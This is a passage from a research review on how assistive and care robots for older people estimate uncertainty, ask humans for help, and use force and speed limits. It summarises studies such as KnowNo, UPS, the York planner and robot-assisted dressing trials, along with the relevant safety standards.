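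Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee explores safely. When it acts on its own beliefs, a wrong generalisation can still lead it into a trap. If a robot is sure the waxed floor is like any other, it expects to learn nothing from a helper there, so it is unlikely to ask for help.

### KnowNo

Robots that take spoken or written instructions need a rule for when to ask for help that works with a language model. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called KnowNo. A large language model lists four possible next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. The robot keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. It acts if one option remains and asks a person if several do.

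Suppose a woman asks a robot for her pills, and the shelf holds a morning box and an evening box. The robot keeps each option to which its model gives a probability of at least 0.2, and asks her which one she means if more than one remains. It asks if the probabilities are 0.55 for the morning box and 0.35 for the evening box, but fetches the morning box without asking if they are 0.9 and 0.06. Conformal prediction uses 400 example tasks with known answers to set the threshold so that the right option remains in the set as often as the designer requires. For tasks with several steps, it uses the lowest probability that the model gave the right option at any step of each example, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

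KnowNo needed frequent help to meet its targets. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75 per cent. It completed 74 per cent of the tasks, against 38 per cent without help, but it asked for help at 58 per cent of steps and in 92 per cent of trials. In an office kitchen, where the target was 85 per cent, a mobile robot chose a correct plan in 87 per cent of trials and asked for help in 67 per cent. It completed only 76 per cent of the tasks, because the guarantee holds only if the robot can carry out the plan it chooses. Across the experiments, KnowNo still needed 10 to 24 per cent less help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with.

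### Successors that ask less

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists several related methods, among them one that separates ambiguous requests from difficult ones. Others try to reduce the number of questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, train the language model with the threshold in mind. Once the right action is in the set, training penalises the model for giving any other action a probability above the threshold. They tested a small model in a simulated grid world with six actions. Without any training on the task, the model kept all six actions in the set and so asked at every step. After training, the results were:

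| Required success | Steps with a question, ordinary training | Steps with a question, CoFineLLM | Missions without a question, CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 38.3% |

When the requirement was 95 per cent, CoFineLLM finished 49.8 per cent of missions without a question, compared with 41.2 per cent for ordinary training. But its advantage nearly disappears at 96 per cent, and the robot asks more questions as the requirement becomes stricter. A care robot that may fail in only one lift in 1,000 would need 99.9 per cent. Conformal prediction needs at least 999 examples to give a finite threshold at that level. Ren and colleagues took about four hours to label 400 examples of tasks with several steps, so 999 would take about ten hours, and the robot might still ask about nearly everything.

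*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses KnowNo's other weakness, the assumption that the robot can do what it plans. The paper's system, UPS, draws ten possible movements from the robot's policy, and a world model predicts where each would lead. One vision-language model describes the outcomes in words, and another judges which fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra choice. If one movement remains after calibration, the robot carries it out. If several choices remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take the controls and correct the movement, and it learns from the correction.

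In one test, a user wanted a block put in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. If all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole, an ordinary query to the model strongly favours that hole, even though the user may be left-handed. UPS first has the model list what the user might mean, which brings the left-hand hole back into consideration.

Yuan and colleagues measured help as the share of steps on which a person intervened:

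| Task | UPS | A person watches and steps in at will | The robot asks when an ensemble disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, real arm | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Block, real arm | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Nut on a peg, simulated | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

When a person can step in at any time, the figures leave out the effort of watching every movement, so they understate the burden. But Yuan and colleagues also count each verbal question as a single step, however long the person takes to answer. That favours UPS, since answering may take more effort than one step suggests, for example when an older person has to put down her book and find her glasses. Their target was 85 per cent, which is reasonable for handling cups but much too low for lifting people.

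### When the helper is absent or wrong

None of these guarantees covers a helper who fails to answer or answers wrongly. Ren and colleagues assume that the person answers faithfully and leave human error to future work. Plaut and colleagues assume in their proofs that the helper follows one fixed policy and always answers before the agent acts.

The woman's daughter may not pick up the phone at three in the morning. The robot most needs an answer in unfamiliar states, where its own data are weakest, so it needs a fallback policy for when nobody answers. Waiting is a poor fallback if the woman will try to get up alone. There is also no time for a conversation halfway through a lift, so the robot has to ask before she leaves the chair. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a helper may not always be available, and suggest that future agents could learn from bad experiences short of catastrophe,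 as people do after food poisoning. A robot might learn this way from a stumble that did not end in a fall, but their present theory does not cover this kind of learning.

The right person to ask also depends on the question. The woman knows best which cup she wants, but she may not know whether her knee will hold. If she has dementia, she may ask for the morning pills at night and give a different answer an hour later. KnowNo would treat either answer as correct. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee does not hold in this case, because it requires a single policy that matches every answer. A designer could let her decide when any answer is harmless, such as whether to have tea or coffee, and send questions about pills to a carer.

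A wrong answer can do lasting damage. Suppose a carer mistakenly tells the robot to lift from the side. Under the rule of Plaut and colleagues, the robot stores the answer and treats a side lift as familiar whenever its default learner proposes one in a similar state. It then asks the questions that could correct the mistake only at random. In KnowNo, each wrong answer only adds a failure. If the robot asks in 67 per cent of tasks and the person answers wrongly one time in ten, a guaranteed success rate of 85 per cent can drop to about 78 per cent.

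### Tired helpers and automatic approval

Asking more often does not always make the robot safer, because people tire of questions. Suppose five of the robot's decisions in a day are dangerous. If it asks ten questions, it asks about four of the five, and a fresh helper answers 95 per cent of them correctly, so the robot avoids 3.8 dangers on average. If it asks 50 questions, it asks about all five, but a tired helper answers only 70 per cent correctly, so it avoids an average of 3.5. The calculation that deducts 1 point per question for the time and bother leaves out this effect, since each question also makes later answers less reliable.

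A tired helper may start approving everything. Suppose one in ten of a robot's proposed lifts is dangerous, and an attentive carer approves 95 per cent of the safe lifts and 5 per cent of the dangerous ones. After a "yes", the chance that the lift is dangerous falls from 10 per cent to 0.6 per cent. If the carer tires and approves 80 per cent of the dangerous lifts, while still approving 95 per cent of the safe ones, the chance falls only to 8.6 per cent. A robot that still treats the carer's answer as reliable will then go ahead with almost the same risk as if it had not asked.

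Having another model check the actions may not help. Yuan and colleagues point out that language models used as checkers also tend to accept plausible but wrong actions, so they calibrate their own checker.

The form of the question matters too. Cohen and colleagues argue that a helper may never perform some dangerous sequence of actions, simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes it. A carer who would never twist a woman's arm while lifting her might still approve a plan on a screen that includes the twist. In both Mentee and the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, the helper chooses the action instead of approving one. A robot can let the carer choose by asking "How would you lift her?" instead of "May I lift her like this?", although the carer will take longer to answer.

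## Evidence from assistive and care robots

Only trials with older people and their carers can show whether they would tolerate a robot's questions and benefit from its caution. Such trials are rare, and most studies of assistive robots use simulated people or healthy volunteers.

### Finding a route around a person

*Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks* (Hamilton, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2022) presents a planner, designed at the University of York, for a robot that patrols a home to check on a frail person. Both the home and the person were simulated. The planner uses a map of 30 connected locations, and each connection has separate probabilities that the robot will get across, be delayed, or fail permanently. For every trip, the planner finds the shortest route and the route most likely to succeed. A model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities from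 such a map, works out each route's chance of success, and the robot takes the better one.

The planner also predicts the person's path and assigns a higher risk to connections where the robot and the person might meet. In one example, this cut the chance of success on the robot's preferred route from 97 to 40 per cent, so the robot took a detour with a 96 per cent chance. If the next move has less than a 90 per cent chance of success, the robot stays where it is and asks the person to go to one of four places out of its way. If the robot stays still for ten steps in a row, the mission counts as a failure.

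Hamilton and colleagues simulated 25,000 missions at each level of unpredictability, from 0 for a person who moved only on request to 1 for the most erratic:

| Unpredictability | Missions completed | Missions with a request to move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 45.5% |
| 0.3 | 98.6% | 53.6% |
| 0.5 | 95.9% | 50.7% |
| 0.7 | 91.8% | 44.6% |
| 1 | 88.5% | 24.3% |

Even the most predictable person could stall the robot. When she stood in the middle of the home, she could have gone in several directions, so the robot's next move fell below the threshold and it kept holding and asking. Only 3 per cent of missions with five requests succeeded, compared with 83 per cent at a level of 0.3, because there the person was more likely to wander off by herself. Hamilton and colleagues expect that with a lower threshold the robot would move more often but also fail more often. They counted stalls and breakdowns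 together, so their results do not show how many missions failed because of caution alone.

At most levels, the robot asked the person to move in about half of the missions, and occasionally five or six times in one mission. The simulated person always cooperated, but a real person who is unsteady on her feet would have to get up and walk, which might put her at more risk than the robot driving past her chair.

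The York group later tested its framework on a real TIAGo, a wheeled robot, in a home-like setting and published the work as *Adaptive planning for assistive-care robotic missions* (2026). The robot did tasks such as fetching things for a simple meal while a person moved about. Stefanakos (2026), in *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots*, reports that it chose safer and sometimes longer routes as the person became less predictable. When no route was safe enough, it asked the person to move, or paused and watched until one opened up. Stefanakos gives no success rates and does not describe the participants, so the tests are evidence that the planner works on a real machine but not that it suits older people. The robot relied on separate sensors and safety mechanisms, rather than its predictions, to avoid collisions, even when the person did something the planner had not predicted.

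### Learning to help simulated people

The York planner follows rules its designers wrote. In a related project, Zhang, Stefanakos and colleagues used reinforcement learning to drive a robot through a simulated care kitchen, where a person with mild impairments walks about and the chairs change position over time (*Towards Lifelong Social Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments*, 2023). One component predicts where the person will soon be, and the learned policy uses this prediction along with the distances to obstacles and the position of the target. The paper describes work in progress and gives no collision figures. A later version by Zhang and colleagues added safety constraints and a step that selects safe actions. In the simulated kitchen, it collided less often than an ordinary reinforcement-learning robot but earned slightly less reward.

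Touching a person is harder to simulate. *Improving Assistive Robotics with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a simulator called Assistive Gym to train robot arms to feed a virtual patient, wash the patient in bed and scratch an itch. Assistive Gym limits the force an arm can apply, so policies are never trained on the results of a stronger push. *Reducing Risk for Assistive Reinforcement Learning Policies with Diffusion Models* (2024) used the same simulator and trained a policy on the first successful attempts of another, partly trained policy. The new policy outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the paper uses "risk" to mean the risk of failing at the task, which leaves out the risk that a robot completes the task but hurts someone.

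Robots that converse with people also have trouble finding enough people to learn from. Mehri Shervedani, Li and colleagues designed a system that decides how a robot should respond to an older adult during a shared task (*Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Robots Collaborating with Humans*, 2023). Because data were sparse, they trained it on a simulated user before trying it with human participants. In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction* (2025), a large language model simulated a person with dementia, and a robot carer learned to guide this simulated person through daily activities. The robot sometimes misjudged the simulated person's state. Dementia specialists have yet to assess whether the exchanges resemble real ones, and trials with people who have Alzheimer's disease are still to come.

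A simulation can count both wrongful interventions and failures to act. *HomeLoop* (2026), a benchmark for robots connected to household sensors, found that wrongful interventions generally outnumbered missed ones, although one of the tested models, Gemma, often failed to act when it should have. On a matched set of tasks involving hazards, Gemma succeeded 70.6 per cent of the time in the benchmark's main house but 47.1 per cent of the time in ten others. The benchmark used simplified simulations of residents and no real robots.

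### Dressing an arm the camera cannot see

A robot that dresses someone cannot keep its distance, because its gripper has to stay close to the arm for the sleeve to fit over it. The cloth may also hide the elbow from the camera. Li (2025) proposes methods for both problems in *Personalizing Robot Assistance under Uncertainty about the Human*.

The first method estimates a region that should contain the hidden elbow. It uses two models based on Gaussian process regression, one for how the elbow moves and one for how its position affects the force on the gripper. At each step, the robot predicts a region for the elbow, works out which positions would fit the latest force reading, and keeps a region that covers the overlap. The regions grow where the models have little data. In dressing experiments, they contained the true elbow position 92 per cent of the time, although they were much smaller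 than the regions from earlier methods. A robot that treated everything outside the region as empty space would still be wrong about the elbow about 8 per cent of the time.

The second method plans the gripper's movements. The robot draws an ellipsoid around the predicted position of the hand and repeats it along a straight line to the shoulder, so that the ellipsoids cover the arm. Suppose they are spheres with a radius of 5 cm, and the armhole allows the gripper to be at most 8 cm from the line. A robot that must avoid all contact has 3 cm to work in. If the person moves in an unfamiliar way, the radius may grow to 9 cm. No position would then satisfy both limits, so the robot freezes. Making the robot more cautious would enlarge the spheres further.

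Li's solution is to redefine a safe movement as one in which, at every moment, the gripper either stays clear of the region where the arm might be or moves so gently, relative to the arm, that a collision would do no harm. The robot in the example can therefore enter the 9 cm spheres at low speed and finish the sleeve. In dressing tasks, the new rule cut the time by 78 per cent without compromising safety. With armhole limits of 8 and 8.5 cm, dressing was much faster under the new rule than under a ban on contact, but at 9 cm it was only slightly faster.

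A robot that is allowed to make gentle contact still needs an uncertainty estimate. It must account for how fast the person might move, because a slow gripper offers little protection if she jerks her arm into it. The planner also assumes that her shoulder stays still and her arm does not bend. Its first data came from a person getting dressed without help, which many of the robot's intended users cannot do.

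### Forces, snags and reports of pain

A simpler dressing robot can work without estimating its own uncertainty. Rafiq, James and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing*, tested one on two healthy volunteers from their research group. The robot measures the force on its arm and treats up to 15 newtons as normal, 15 to 35 as a possible snag, and anything above 35 (about the weight of 3.6 kg) as hazardous. The researchers based these thresholds on 28 trials in which an occupational therapist pulled a sleeve onto seven healthy people, who held their arms the way stroke patients with stiff muscles do.

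Rafiq and colleagues deliberately snagged the sleeve. In one recorded case, the robot paused within 5 milliseconds of the force passing 35 newtons, then let its arm yield so that the volunteer could free the cloth, and resumed about five seconds later. In other trials, the robot backed up and tried a different path on its own.

| Who freed the sleeve | Trials | Hazardous snags | Resolved | Task abandoned |
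|---|---|---|---|---|
| The volunteer | 12 | 31 | 25 | 6 |
| The robot | 9 | 23 | 20 | 3 |

More than 80 per cent of the snags were resolved in both rows, but what matters to the person is whether she ends up dressed. Each abandoned task ended the trial, so half of the trials in the first row and a third of those in the second stopped before the sleeve was on. Accidental snags would presumably be rarer than the ones in these trials. In three further trials without any of these controls, the force rose to between 40 and 60 newtons, and each time the volunteer had to press the emergency stop, which someone with weak hands or dementia might not be able to do.

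The volunteers also reported simulated pain by typing to a chatbot. The robot slowed down after each complaint and ended the trial when it could go no slower. It ended two of three trials at the elbow and completed the third. Force readings can't show how much a pull hurts an arthritic shoulder. In one of the trials that ended early, the force had peaked at only about 5 newtons before the first complaint, too low for the force threshold to have stopped the robot.

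Other recent work has moved from simulation to real robots. *CarryOn* (2026) tested a safety filter on an assistive robot that had to avoid obstacles. The robot's learned policy completed all 20 runs without contact when the filter was on, but none of 20 when it was off. Twenty runs without contact are still compatible with a contact rate of up to about 14 per cent. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) tested caregiving skills in many simulated homes, then ran user studies of two caregiving tasks with two real robots.

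### Protection from speed and force limits

A speed limit protects people even when the robot's models are wrong, because it doesn't depend on predicting the collision. The energy of a moving part is half its mass times the square of its speed, so a 4 kg part carries 2 joules at 1 metre per second but only 0.125 joules at 0.25 metres per second. This reduction is the same whether the robot has mistaken an arm for a cushion or has never seen an arm in that position. Similarly, a force limit makes the dressing robot stop pulling at 35 newtons, whether the cause is a caught sleeve, a stiff elbow or an error in its plan.

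The designer still has to choose suitable limits. In *Research status of elderly-care robots and safe human-robot interaction methods*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) note that frail older people often have osteoporosis and muscle weakness, so limits that suit healthy volunteers may be too high for them. Rafiq and colleagues expect to adjust their thresholds for older people and stroke patients.

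The right limit also depends on what the person is doing. Suppose a 60 kg woman stands with her centre of gravity 8 cm inside the edge of her feet. Her weight resists tipping with 60 × 9.8 × 0.08 = 47 newton-metres, so a steady push at shoulder height, 1.3 metres up, will tip her over if it exceeds 36 newtons and she does not react. If she is leaning and has only 4 cm to spare, 18 newtons are enough. The dressing robot would classify an 18-newton force as a possible snag and carry on, which may be fine for someone sitting in a chair.

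When a robot lifts a person, a low force limit can itself cause injury. A woman who puts 20 kg of her weight on the robot's arm presses on it with about 196 newtons. If the arm yields at 35 newtons, she falls. The robot therefore needs a limit on how hard it may push her and a separate guarantee that it will keep holding her up.

### Standards and law

The main international safety standard for personal care robots is ISO 13482, first published in 2014. It covers robots including mobile servants, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them, but not medical devices. It requires the manufacturer to identify hazards, including wrong decisions by the robot, and assess the risk of each. The manufacturer must then reduce each risk, first through the design itself, then through protective devices, and finally through instructions and warnings. The standard does not specify how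 a learned policy should estimate its uncertainty. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

In the European Union, the 2023 Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, so in December 2026 manufacturers can still sell new robots under the directive. The regulation requires an independent body to assess systems that perform a safety function and whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Such a machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. A safety filter that keeps learning in the woman's home would probably need this outside assessment, while a fixed force limit would not need it on these grounds. The limits on task and space also restrict what a robot may explore, but actions within them can still be unsafe.

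Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards have adapted more slowly than the technology has advanced. Rafiq and colleagues add that existing ISO standards for physical contact between people and robots deal mainly with industry, where the people are usually trained workers.

### When a person's health changes

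A care robot's data about a person go out of date sooner than a factory robot's data about a steel part, because the person's condition changes. Potter, Hawley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assistive Robotics for Healthy Aging* that frailty can get worse but can also be partly reversed with the right help. Zhang and colleagues expect a person's speed and paths to change as an impairment develops.

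Suppose that over 200 mornings, a robot has carried an average of 10 kg of a woman's weight as she stood up, with a standard deviation of 3 kg. After two weeks in hospital, she needs 25 kg of support. If the robot averages all its data equally, its estimate after ten more mornings is 10.7 kg, with a standard error of about 0.3 kg. The estimate is far too low and its standard error is misleadingly small, because the robot still counts the old mornings as evidence of how much support she needs now.

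The robot could give each morning's data 10 per cent less weight than the next morning's. Its estimate after ten mornings would then be 19.8 kg. But the robot would effectively never have more than about 19 mornings of data, so the standard error would never fall below 0.7 kg, even if she stayed the same for years. Neither method protects her on the first morning home from hospital. To protect her then, somebody has to tell the robot that she has been in hospital, or the robot has to start again with gentle assistance and a carer present after any long absence.

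The opposite error occurs if the woman regains her strength and the robot goes on carrying 25 kg, because she then gets less exercise than she could manage. Yang (2026) writes that too much and too little assistance both undermine people's ability to keep living at home, and also warns of robots that interfere with people's decisions because of assumptions about what they need. Sun (2024) developed a method that continually updates a robot's estimate of what a person can do and disables actions that require more. Two of its three experiments were in simulation. A robot that disables an action also stops collecting evidence about it, so the robot would have to offer the harder version occasionally to detect that the woman has recovered.

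### Unspoken discomfort and refused help

Many of the safeguards in these studies depend on the person speaking up or responding. The dressing robot slows down only after a complaint, and the York planner expects people to understand and comply with a request to move. Zhao and colleagues note that declining speech, movement and emotional expression make it hard for frail people to convey what care they want. If a robot takes silence to mean comfort, it will record the least discomfort for the people who complain least, and a policy that learns from those records will treat them most roughly. The robot could watch for signs such as a stiffening arm, but a designer would have to check those signs with the people it will care for, since healthy volunteers who act out pain may show it differently.

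The person may not report a refusal either. In the York simulations, 11.6 per cent of missions failed at an unpredictability of 0.9, against 0.18 per cent when the person moved only on request. If a robot that brought three meals a day failed at those rates, the woman would miss a meal about every three days at the higher rate and about twice a year at the lower. The missions were patrols, so these figures are only illustrations. The results suggest that the people who move most erratically, perhaps because of dementia, would be left without help most often. Neither the York simulations nor the dressing trials measured what happened to a person after the robot gave up, such as whether she went hungry or walked to the kitchen alone.

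### What has been tried with older adults

Robots have worked among older people for weeks at a time, but mostly without touching them. *Robot deployment in long-term care* describes a mobile robot that accompanied physiotherapy sessions during a 30-day stay in a care facility. Therapists reported navigation problems more often than any others, and these did the most to make the robot seem less useful. Sometimes it stopped and could not continue even after several minutes. Such stops were rare, and the researchers attribute them to the immaturity of the prototype. In one case, an added computer had lost power, but a stop caused by a fault is as unhelpful to people waiting to walk as one made out of caution.

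A more recent example is a robot in New Hampshire that reminds a man with dementia to eat and drink but does not lift or dress him. Potter and colleagues held workshops with older people and carers about daily difficulties and imagined robots. They conclude that few assistive robots are in everyday use despite years of research. Begum, Ghattas and colleagues (2025) report in *Technical Framework for a Care Robot* that separate tools exist for perceiving, planning and acting in a home, but that no integrated solution does.

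The methods for safe exploration are further from this kind of use. SOOPER and SBSRL learned on remote-controlled cars. UNISafe was tested on keeping a Jenga tower standing, and the planner that considers the worst k of N models was tested on classifying pictures and driving on a grid. KnowNo was tested on sorting toy food and on tasks in an office kitchen. None of these experiments involved physical care of an older adult. SafeOpt has come closer to patients through its use in deep brain stimulation, but it adjusts a device's settings and does not move anyone's body. The evidence on using learning with uncertainty estimates to help an older person out of a chair still comes from simulated people, healthy volunteers and objects.
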